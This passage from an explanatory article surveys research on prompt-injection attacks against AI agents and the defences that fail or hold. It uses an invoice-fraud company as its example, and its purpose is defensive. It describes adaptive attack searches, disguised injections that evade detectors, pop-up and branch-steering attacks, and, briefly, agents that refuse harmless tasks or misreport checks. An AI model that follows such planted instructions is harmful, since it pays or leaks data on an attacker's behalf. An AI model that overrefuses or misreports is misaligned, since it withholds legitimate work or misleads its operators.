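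Their main attack on agents was an automated search. One language model proposed an injection, the researchers ran it against the protected agent, and another model scored how close it came to succeeding. The first model then used the scores and the agent's responses to write better versions. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also saw the detector's verdict and confidence. The search could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table compares the search with one static attack included in AgentDojo.

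| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

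Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four rows list detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags a possible injection if the agent still makes the same tool calls.

GPT-5 Mini was vulnerable to adaptive attacks with or without a defence, even though the static results made it look safe in both cases. Some defences helped, with Spotlighting reducing the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, but others made no difference. The apparent increase to 81% with Protect AI may not be real, because its figures leave out some scenarios.

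The detectors failed partly because many of the successful injections contained no threats or orders to ignore earlier instructions. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's own task, much as a real office document might. A detector that flagged such text would also flag many legitimate documents. The detectors already disrupted harmless tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of these tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

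Defences that rely on training or secrecy did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% under static attack and 96% under the search. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On a Llama model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% when the attacker did.

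Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could compare participants with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of them attempted some scenarios and the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

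Other studies also found that attacks adapted to a defence can evade it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences, and according to Munirathinam their attacks beat every one more than half the time. Munirathinam also attacked one of his own detectors, which caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 after he adapted them to it. In a similar trial, 20 attacks all evaded a different detector, but his full set of detectors caught every one. That is some support for using several methods, but he had designed those attacks to evade only one. Nasr and colleagues report evading combinations of detectors as well.

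A June 2026 paper by He and colleagues found a smaller effect. For each of seven defences, they recorded the highest success rate any attack achieved. On a small Qwen model, these peaks averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. They used 420 cases for the static attacks but, to save money, only 40 for the adaptive ones, which they chose from cases where the model was vulnerable. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

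### Instructions on a web page

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse the web partly or entirely through screenshots. They placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up displayed an ordinary request, such as to sign in again, but its button led to a malicious page or download. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the harmful step, such as typing into a fake login form.

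The attacker could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. Across the defences, the attack's success rate averaged 91.87% against agents that saw only screenshots and 91.99% against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

Those averages don't measure how much adaptation helps, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time without any defence, and most defences barely reduced this. Adaptation did help against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard, which examines the screenshot, had limited the success rate to 24.3% for screenshot-only agents and 15.9% for the others. After adaptation, the rates were 78.3% and 80.6%.

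A validator that inspects only the screenshot can't detect the change either, because the button's destination is in the page's code and doesn't appear in the picture. A harmless pop-up and a malicious one can therefore look identical.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the other agents. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks. The attack success rates before retraining match those for the original pop-ups, so the test doesn't seem to include attacks adapted to the retrained detector.

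All of these attacks were developed against an agent built on a small open model. Operators of larger commercial agents can learn from how the defences failed, but shouldn't expect the same percentages.

### Is PromptArmor an exception?

The main contrary result is PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose language model to find and delete injections. Shi and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time when GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the judge.

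PromptArmor was tested against AgentVigil, an automated method that generates attack templates and keeps the ones that work. The five best templates AgentVigil developed against the protected agent succeeded only 36.99% of the time, even with PromptArmor removed. Templates it developed against an unprotected agent succeeded 70.48% of the time without PromptArmor and never with it.

The result may favour PromptArmor, if getting past the judge requires an attacker to weaken the injection so much that it no longer works well. It may also mean that the search was poor. A few general templates are also an easier test than an injection tailored to each scenario over hundreds of queries, which the other defences faced in Nasr and colleagues' study. That study didn't include PromptArmor, and Shi and colleagues didn't use human attackers.

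MELON's record is a reason for caution about PromptArmor. In Shi and colleagues' own comparison, static attacks on an agent protected by MELON succeeded only 3.18% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search later beat MELON in most scenarios, though with other models. PromptArmor may well be stronger, since its judge is more capable than a small classifier and can take the user's task into account. But the attacks used to test it were closer to Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt than to those that defeated the other defences.

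### How much effort would a real attacker make?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often attacks will succeed against an operator's system.

The search didn't need many queries, though. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Against PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 46. A fraudster who tested one injection a week on the invoice company would need most of a year to make that many queries.

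A sensible fraudster would develop the attack away from the company's system. Anyone can download PIGuard, connect it to their own agent and run the search in private, then send the company only the finished injection. In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups developed against one agent and tried them on two others behind the same defences, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. Keeping the choice of validator secret makes this harder, but MELON's results suggest that secrecy alone may not be enough.

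Money doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. The prizes averaged $500 for each of the contest's 40 challenges, less than a single fraudulent invoice might earn. The prize money understates the labour involved, because most participants presumably won nothing. But an attacker can reuse a successful injection against many companies, as long as those companies use similar agents and detectors.

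A sceptic would argue that criminals prefer the easiest method that works, as Apruzzese and colleagues found with phishing, and that most injections on live websites are crude. A detector can be very useful against such attackers. Suppose the company faces 100 injections a year, of which 98 are copied from the web and two come from a careful search. If the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro applied, about 31 would succeed with no defence and only one or two with PIGuard. If all 100 came from a careful search, PIGuard would still let 71 through.

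## What limits the damage from an input that passes validation?

An operator who expects some attacks to pass validation can make the model harder to mislead, restrict what a misled model can do, or both. Suppose n attacks a year reach the model, each misleads it with probability p, and each success costs L. Then

expected loss = n × p × L

If 100 injected invoices reach the agent in a year, 2% of them work and each success costs £50,000, the company can expect to lose £100,000 that year. Halving either the success rate or the loss per success would save the same amount. But the success rate depends partly on the attacker's skill, whereas the loss per success depends on what the company allows the agent to do.

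### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to make the loss J small on average over the training examples. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them. In the version Madry and colleagues published in 2017, the training software runs projected gradient descent against the current model to find a damaging δ for each image. It then adjusts the weights to make the model label the altered images correctly before moving to the next batch. With ten attack steps, each batch takes about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one. The search only approximates the maximum, so doing well in training doesn't prove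 that a model resists every permitted change.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each entry with the same set of strong attacks. In one of its best results for CIFAR-10, a classifier trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 labelled about 94% of unaltered images correctly and about 74% of attacked ones. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. An ordinary classifier can label more than 99% of unaltered images correctly but almost none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but it somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images and still leaves about one attacked image in four mislabelled.

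The protection is also mostly limited to the changes used in training. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a road sign with stickers. The invoice company would have to train its fraud model on changes a fraudster can make, such as cutting the bill by up to £1,000 or waiting another fortnight. A model trained this way would probably hold the £9,100 invoice. It would also hold more genuine invoices of about that size from suppliers with recent bank details, because they look the same.

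### A guarantee within a small distance

Randomised smoothing gives up some accuracy in return for a proof. The operator adds random noise with standard deviation s to every number in the input, classifies many noisy copies, and uses the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and pB the highest probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change shorter than R can alter the answer, where

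R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Moving the input by 0.64 moves its noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations. At worst, this lowers pA from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises pB from 0.1 to 0.5. The most common label therefore can't change unless the attacker moves the input by at least 0.64.

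The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a guarantee with a fixed radius covers a smaller change to each value as the number of values grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 2.9 levels out of 255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers a change of only 0.4 of a level to every value.

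The operator also has to estimate pA by running the model on many noisy copies of each input. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides details the model needs.

Suppose that, for the fraud model, a distance of 1 corresponds to a £2,000 change in the invoice amount. A radius of 0.64 then covers any change of less than £1,280 if the other features stay the same. If the model held the £9,800 invoice with that certificate, it would also hold the same invoice at £9,100. But the noise has a standard deviation of £1,000, so the model can no longer distinguish well between invoices that differ by a few hundred pounds.

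The certificate shows that a label is stable but doesn't show that it is correct, so a forged scan with a convincing tumour could receive a certified diagnosis of cancer.

### Why the meaning of text has no such radius

A certificate needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs should get the same answer. That assumption is reasonable for small changes to a photograph. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and a paraphrase can replace every word but keep the meaning. Measuring the distance between embeddings doesn't solve this, because the embedding model can misrepresent what a passage means.

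Researchers can certify narrower properties, such as whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a few words are swapped for any synonyms on a fixed list. An attacker who writes an invoice isn't limited to such swaps. They can add a paragraph of any length, and the result needn't be close to any legitimate invoice.

Some small changes to the text should change the agent's output. If an honest supplier corrects one digit of the total, the payment should change too. Whether the company wants the agent to respond to a change depends on what the change means and who made it.

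### Training a language model to rank its instructions

Developers can still train a language model to resist injections without a certificate. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to follow its instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message first, then the developer, the user, and tool results.

They define the ranking with sets of acceptable responses. Let B be the responses that are still acceptable, and C the responses that the next source's instructions allow. If B and C overlap, the model must choose from the overlap. Otherwise, it ignores the lower-ranked instructions and keeps B.

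If the developer requires a purchase-order check and an invoice contains an instruction to skip it, the model cannot follow both, so it should ignore the instruction in the invoice. But the rule, read literally, applies only when instructions conflict. A planted request to email the supplier file to an outsider does not conflict with anything unless someone with more authority has prohibited it. The company's standing instructions therefore need to set general limits, such as never sending data to an address found in an invoice.

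The training resembles adversarial training for images. An attacker model receives the higher-ranked instruction, for example to keep a PIN secret, and writes a message meant to make the target model break it. The attacker tests the message on the target and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. Developers then train the target on the final version. A short program scores each answer, which makes it harder for the target to earn a good score by fooling a judge.

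A model could also score well by refusing everything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these examples, the model's score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

They applied the method to GPT-5 Mini and paid 127 people to attack the result. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

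| Model | Attackers' success rate per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The same model also serves as the output monitor, checking whether each answer respects the ranking. Attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, so less effort doesn't explain their lower success. But the tasks were of the same types as those used in training, which favours the trained model. On a fixed set of agent injections, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, a much better result than in the contest.

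In another test, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the finished defence. The attacker's success rate started low and kept rising as training continued, but more slowly when the output monitor was on. The training that made the defended model more resistant also made it slightly worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

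### Resisting injections without ignoring the document

Training can also make a model too reluctant to act. An invoice agent that distrusts everything in a document might refuse to look up the purchase order the invoice cites. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in models trained with earlier methods. In one example, a model had permission to change a password and could retrieve the verification code itself, but stopped and asked the user for the code.

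Their method starts with a frozen copy of the model completing a task without any injection. Software records the probabilities the copy gives to each next token. A second copy then receives the same task, sometimes with an injection in a tool's result, and training adjusts its weights to reproduce the recorded probabilities:

minimise over θ the sum over i of KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ and pᵢ are the frozen and second copies' probabilities at token i, and KL measures how far apart they are. The second copy learns to behave as if the injection weren't there, while still using the legitimate parts of the document. Many of the training tasks require the model to follow genuine guidance from a tool.

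On AgentDojo, a small open Gemma model gave these results:

| Training | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| SecAlign++ (an earlier method) | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

RAISED clearly preserves more of the model's usefulness than SecAlign++. Its security is less certain, because it was tested only against static attacks. MetaSecAlign, from the same family as SecAlign++, also resisted static attacks but not Nasr and colleagues' search.

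*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) shows that the ranking of defences can change when attackers adapt to them. The researchers trained models to react to an injected prompt as they would to a clean one, by matching either the outputs or the internal activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, one set of static attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. When they trained an attacker model against each defence, the rates were 57.4% and 37.0%, so activation training held up better although it had seemed weaker. Neither method held up on a small Gemma model. The adaptive attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, so these rates don't predict how often someone could obtain a payment.

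Training against more varied attacks may help. He and colleagues argue that an attacker model tends to repeat one successful trick, so they gave theirs an extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks didn't explain. This may partly explain why adaptive attacks rarely succeeded against their defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but no result above rules it out.

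### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, accepts that a model may fall for an injection and limits what happens next. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. In the invoice company, it would work like this:

1. A privileged language model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a program that extracts the amount and order number from each invoice, looks up the order, pays the supplier's registered account if the amounts match, and otherwise refers the invoice to the clerk.
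2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the text of each invoice as a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs the amount, a quarantined language model reads the invoice and returns it. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the values and their origins against a policy, which might forbid payments to any account number taken from an invoice.

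Only the quarantined model reads the planted paragraph. The paragraph may cause that model to return a wrong amount, but it can't add a transfer to the program or remove the comparison with the purchase order, because the model that writes the program never reads it. This holds for any wording of the paragraph, as long as the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

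*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL on their own version of the benchmark, which has the same 97 user tasks but divides the tools among several agents. They left out the policies in step 4 and used 949 attacked cases for each model.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks successful without CaMeL | Attacks successful with CaMeL |
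|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The older models completed roughly half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. The drop was smaller for the newer models, probably because they write better programs. Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks.

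CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task performance by 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. But the benchmark's attacks are static, so this result doesn't show that a strong model can do without CaMeL. Its advantage would appear against an attacker who searched for better attacks.

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after reading the data. If an invoice covers two purchase orders, an ordinary agent can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for more than one.

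All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. For example, the invoice agent might summarise an invoice and put the summary in a request to an email agent. The email agent's privileged model treats the whole request as trusted, including any instruction left in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's privileged model receives only the instructions. No attacks then succeeded against any model, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the tasks.

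### False data inside a permitted action

CaMeL protects the plan, but the plan still uses facts from untrusted documents. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that systems like this constrain tool calls without checking whether the model has judged the data correctly. If a fraudulent invoice lists a false amount and the program is written to pay the listed amount, the interpreter will pay it.

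An attacker can also influence which branch of the program runs. The invoice program might refer a bill to the clerk if the supplier mentions new bank details. Text that causes the quarantined model to output "no" would bypass that check without adding any new action.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans included a step to close any cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one could get an agent to click through to a malicious site. Policies help less here than with payments, because the same click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

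Computer use also makes planning harder. Foerster and colleagues' programs needed an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading commercial models.

The interpreter's records can be incomplete too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that a guarantee based on tracking data covers only what is tracked. Suppose the program sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if the invoice exceeds the order. If the quarantined model reports a falsely low amount, "approved" stays yes. The interpreter may still treat that value as trusted, even though the invoice determined it.

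*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's first request completely. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into that request, any text an attacker has put in the email reaches the privileged model. The paper also mentions manipulated outputs and side channels, in which something like a program's running time reveals private information.

### Permissions, confirmation and checks of fact

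Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions it needs for its job. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and propose payments, but not to add suppliers, change bank details or send email to strangers. If the payment system accepts only accounts in the supplier register, and the agent can't edit the register, an injection can't make the agent pay an account the attacker invents.

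Any daily spending limit high enough for legitimate payments would still permit a very large theft. With 3,000 invoices a month averaging £5,000, the company pays out about £15 million a month, or roughly £700,000 per working day. Restricting who the agent can pay limits the damage more than restricting how much it can pay.

Least privilege also makes the agent less useful, because someone else must register suppliers and update their details. Dhouib and colleagues recommend keeping such restrictions even with their own training method.

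The company can require a person to approve riskier actions. If staff spent four minutes on each of 3,000 monthly payments, the reviews would take 200 hours a month, and staff might soon stop reading carefully. Reviewing only unusually large bills and payments to recently changed accounts, say 150 a month, would take ten hours. An attacker who learned the size limit could stay just below it, so the company should review every payment to a recently changed account, whatever the amount.

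The approval screen should take the account, amount and supplier from the payment system and the register. If it shows the agent's explanation instead, the clerk may be reading text the attacker wrote. A statement that the finance director has already approved the bill could mislead the clerk as easily as it could mislead the model.

The payment system could also require an open purchase order, a matching amount and a warehouse record that the goods arrived before it pays. It should make these checks itself, because a misled agent might skip them or report a result it never obtained.

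Unlike CaMeL, fact checks also work against perturbed inputs. The £9,100 invoice gets past the fraud model, but the warehouse has no record of the goods. The check takes time and requires good records. It works poorly for services such as consulting, which involve no delivery to the warehouse, and a dishonest employee could enter a false delivery. If the agent is carelessly given write access to the warehouse system, an injection could also make it create a false delivery record.

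### Checking the output for known secrets

In the April 2026 preprint *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared nine configurations. They placed three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacker model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten attacks per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. The attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

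In more than 20,000 attacks, only configurations with an output filter had no recorded leaks. The filter was ordinary application code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. One configuration used the filter alone, and another combined it with every other defence.

The attacker defeated the input checks in round 39 and plain security rules in round 49. A prompt that assigned priority levels to instructions lasted until round 247, and one that stated the rules at both its beginning and its end lasted until round 277. The priority levels were only words in the prompt, so this isn't a test of Guo and colleagues' training method.

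The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment detected leaks in much the same way as the filter blocked them. Both looked for exact text, so a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter would have escaped the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The preprint also gives a total of 15,000 attacks for six long runs of 5,000 each, which would make 30,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the preprint recommends.

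With the filter removed from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest leak score was 0.10, while a single secret counted for 0.30. The attacker therefore got at most fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name, and no complete secret that the scoring could recognise. The other defences evidently gave some protection together, even though each failed alone.

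The filter's task is easy because the operator knows the secrets in advance. A program can compare every answer with a short list, and no argument in a prompt can change the comparison. Payments have no such list of forbidden values. Whether a £9,100 payment to a particular account is correct or fraudulent can depend on what the company has ordered and received at the time.

An operator can sometimes replace a hard check with an easier one. The company can't list every fraudulent payment, but it can check each payment against a list of its registered suppliers' accounts. That check is as exact as a comparison with known secrets, although it also depends on the accuracy of the list. For secrets, the operator can do something even simpler and keep them out of the prompt so that the model has none to reveal, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

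### What each protection guarantees

| Protection | Attack it addresses | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbation | Nothing beyond measured results | Accuracy on honest inputs, longer training |
| Randomised smoothing | Perturbation | The same label within a known distance, at a stated confidence | Many runs per input, some accuracy |
| Training to rank instructions | Injection | Nothing beyond measured results | Slightly worse answers, some unnecessary refusals |
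| CaMeL | Injection | Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, if the separation holds | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
| Least privilege | Either | The agent can't exceed its permissions | Work that the agent can no longer do |
| Confirmation and fact checks | Either | Only as much as the person or record can establish | Staff time and delay |
| Output filter | Leaks of known secrets | No exact copy of a listed secret in checked answers | Some harmless answers blocked |

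Training is often the easiest protection for operators to adopt, because it comes with the model and changes little about how people use it. It also reduces the number of attacks that other protections have to contain. But the measured success rate, p, may not apply to the next attacker. If someone tested injections privately and sent the company only the most effective ones, p might be 50% instead of 2%. At £50,000 per successful attack, the same 100 attacks would then cost £2.5 million.

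With strict permissions and fact checks, the payment system would pay only registered suppliers, and only for goods the company has ordered and received, even if an attacker hijacked the agent every time. The agent might still pay a genuine bill too early or fail to pay one. To steal money, the attacker would also have to corrupt the supplier register or the delivery records, or already be a supplier with a matching order.

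## How can an operator test a validator and its baseline?

A vendor's test results for a validator are based on other people's inputs, so the invoice company needs to run its own tests. It should first write down which inputs count as legitimate, in more detail than "invoices from our suppliers". It should list the channels (email, the supplier portal, scanned post), the kinds of sender, the languages, the file formats and the period covered, and specify whether awkward cases such as credit notes and duplicate bills count. If the company later accepts inputs outside this definition, its test results don't cover them.

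The company then draws a sample from all the invoices it received, including those that the validator or anyone else removed. A sample of only paid invoices would omit the genuine invoices that the validator wrongly rejected, and the test has to find those errors. Staff need to check the sampled invoices against purchase orders and delivery records to establish which are genuine. At ten minutes each, checking 600 invoices takes 100 hours.

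The company uses one part of the sample as the baseline, another to set the threshold, and the rest to measure the false-positive rate. Measuring that rate on the invoices used to set the threshold would only reproduce the rate the company had chosen. The last part should come from a later month than the others, so that the test includes some of the change in invoices that will occur while the validator is in use.

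### How many examples does a rare group need?

Suppose 1% of honest invoices come from abroad. A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and could easily contain only five or six. If the validator accepts all ten, the company has learned very little. With a true false-positive rate of f for this group, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n invoices is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves

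(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For samples of about 30 or more, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Invoices from the group, none flagged | Upper bound on the group's false-positive rate | Random sample that would contain that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |

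Even if the validator raises no false alarms on ten honest foreign invoices, it might still be rejecting a quarter of all such invoices. The company should therefore oversample by picking 300 foreign invoices directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Only 30 of the 3,000 invoices it receives each month are foreign, so collecting 300 takes ten months. Until then, it can report the wide bound and have staff check any foreign invoices the validator rejects.

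Some cases are too rare even for that. CISA warns that safety-related edge cases in industrial data are hard to capture and that capturing them requires the expertise of the people who run the equipment. Similarly, an accounts clerk might know that one supplier sends a single very large bill every three years.

An operator who oversamples a group has to reweight the results to estimate the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose the company tests 300 invoices from established suppliers and 300 from new ones, and the validator wrongly flags 3 and 85 of them. The pooled rate is 14.7%, but new suppliers send only a tenth of the company's invoices, so the weighted rate is about 3.7%, as in the earlier example. The 1% rate for established suppliers is also imprecise, because three false alarms in 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Measuring a rate near 1% to within half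 a percentage point takes about 1,500 invoices.

### Does the baseline match what arrives?

The company can also test the baseline without the validator. It mixes equal numbers of baseline invoices and recent verified ones, trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and tries the classifier on invoices it hasn't seen. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. In general,

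best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. When new suppliers sent a tenth of the invoices in the earlier example, that distance was 0.068, so even a perfect classifier would be right only 53.4% of the time. Telling 53.4% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 test invoices.

A result clearly above 50% reveals a mismatch, and the features the classifier relies on show where it is. But the baseline may still be unrepresentative if the result is near 50%, since a better classifier might find a difference. The company should give the classifier only the features that the validator uses, because otherwise it may succeed by using the invoice dates.

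### Fixed attacks first

Static attacks are easy to run and reveal obvious failures. The company can test with past frauds against it, altered invoices that still obey the rules for valid records, and published injections. It should place the injections inside real invoice files, because a detector that catches an injection in a short prompt can miss the same words in a document.

If the validator misses none of 300 attacks, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 1%. One miss raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. The company would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss to support a bound of 0.1%.

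These bounds assume 300 independent draws from the attacks the company will face. If the 300 are instead 30 small variations on each of ten templates, and all variations of a template succeed or fail together, the company has only ten independent results and the bound is 26%.

Detection rates can differ between groups as much as false-positive rates do. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, gives the example of a fraud-detection developer who tells operators that the system rejects a smaller share of evasion attacks when the customer has already used the vendor legitimately. An operator who saw only the overall detection rate would miss this weakness, which a fraudster could exploit by taking over an established supplier's email account.

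### Then an attacker with a stated budget

Testing with static attacks, however many, can't bound the miss rate against an adaptive attacker, because that attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose the validator misses 0.5% of a large pool of possible injections. A random test of 300 has a 22% chance of finding no misses. An attacker who can try 1,000 of them on a private copy of the validator has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then sends only that one, so the validator misses close to 100% of this attacker's invoices.

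An adaptive test therefore needs a budget that the company states with the result:

- what the attacker knows about the model and the validator
- whether they see the validator's score or only its decision
- how many queries they may make in each scenario
- how much computing and skilled labour they have
- what counts as success, such as a payment order to the attacker's account

The operator should report the attack's success rate at several query counts, such as 10, 100 and 800. If the rate is still rising at 800 queries, the test ended too early to show where it levels off.

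Large query counts can also make a test look bigger than it is. If an attacker makes 800 queries in each of 20 scenarios and never succeeds, the company has 16,000 queries but only 20 independent results. The upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 14% of similar scenarios, and it applies only to that attacker with a limit of 800 queries per scenario.

An attack may also fail because the attack itself was weak. Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive test of their training method, RAISED, using PISmith, a program that improves injections by trial and error, with its published code and settings. For most combinations of model and defence, the program's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it gave no indication of which injections were promising. They left the runs out of their results rather than present them as a perfect defensive record, writing that "a failed optimization run is not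 evidence of adaptive robustness", and limited their claims to static attacks.

The company can check for this problem by running the same search with the validator switched off. If the search still fails, either the search is broken or the model resists the attacks by itself, and either way the testers learn nothing about the validator from the test. If the reward stays at zero, they can give partial credit, for example when the agent drafts a payment order but leaves out the account number. They can also bring in human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario of Nasr and colleagues' contest, while the automated search failed in almost a third.

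### Measure what the whole system does

A detector's score matters only through its effect on payments, delays and staff time. One number isn't enough to judge a detector, as Dhouib and colleagues' results show for PromptGuard 2 when it filters what an agent reads.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no defence | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
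| Gemma with the filter | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen, no defence | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen with the filter | 88.7% | 58.6% | 2.7% |

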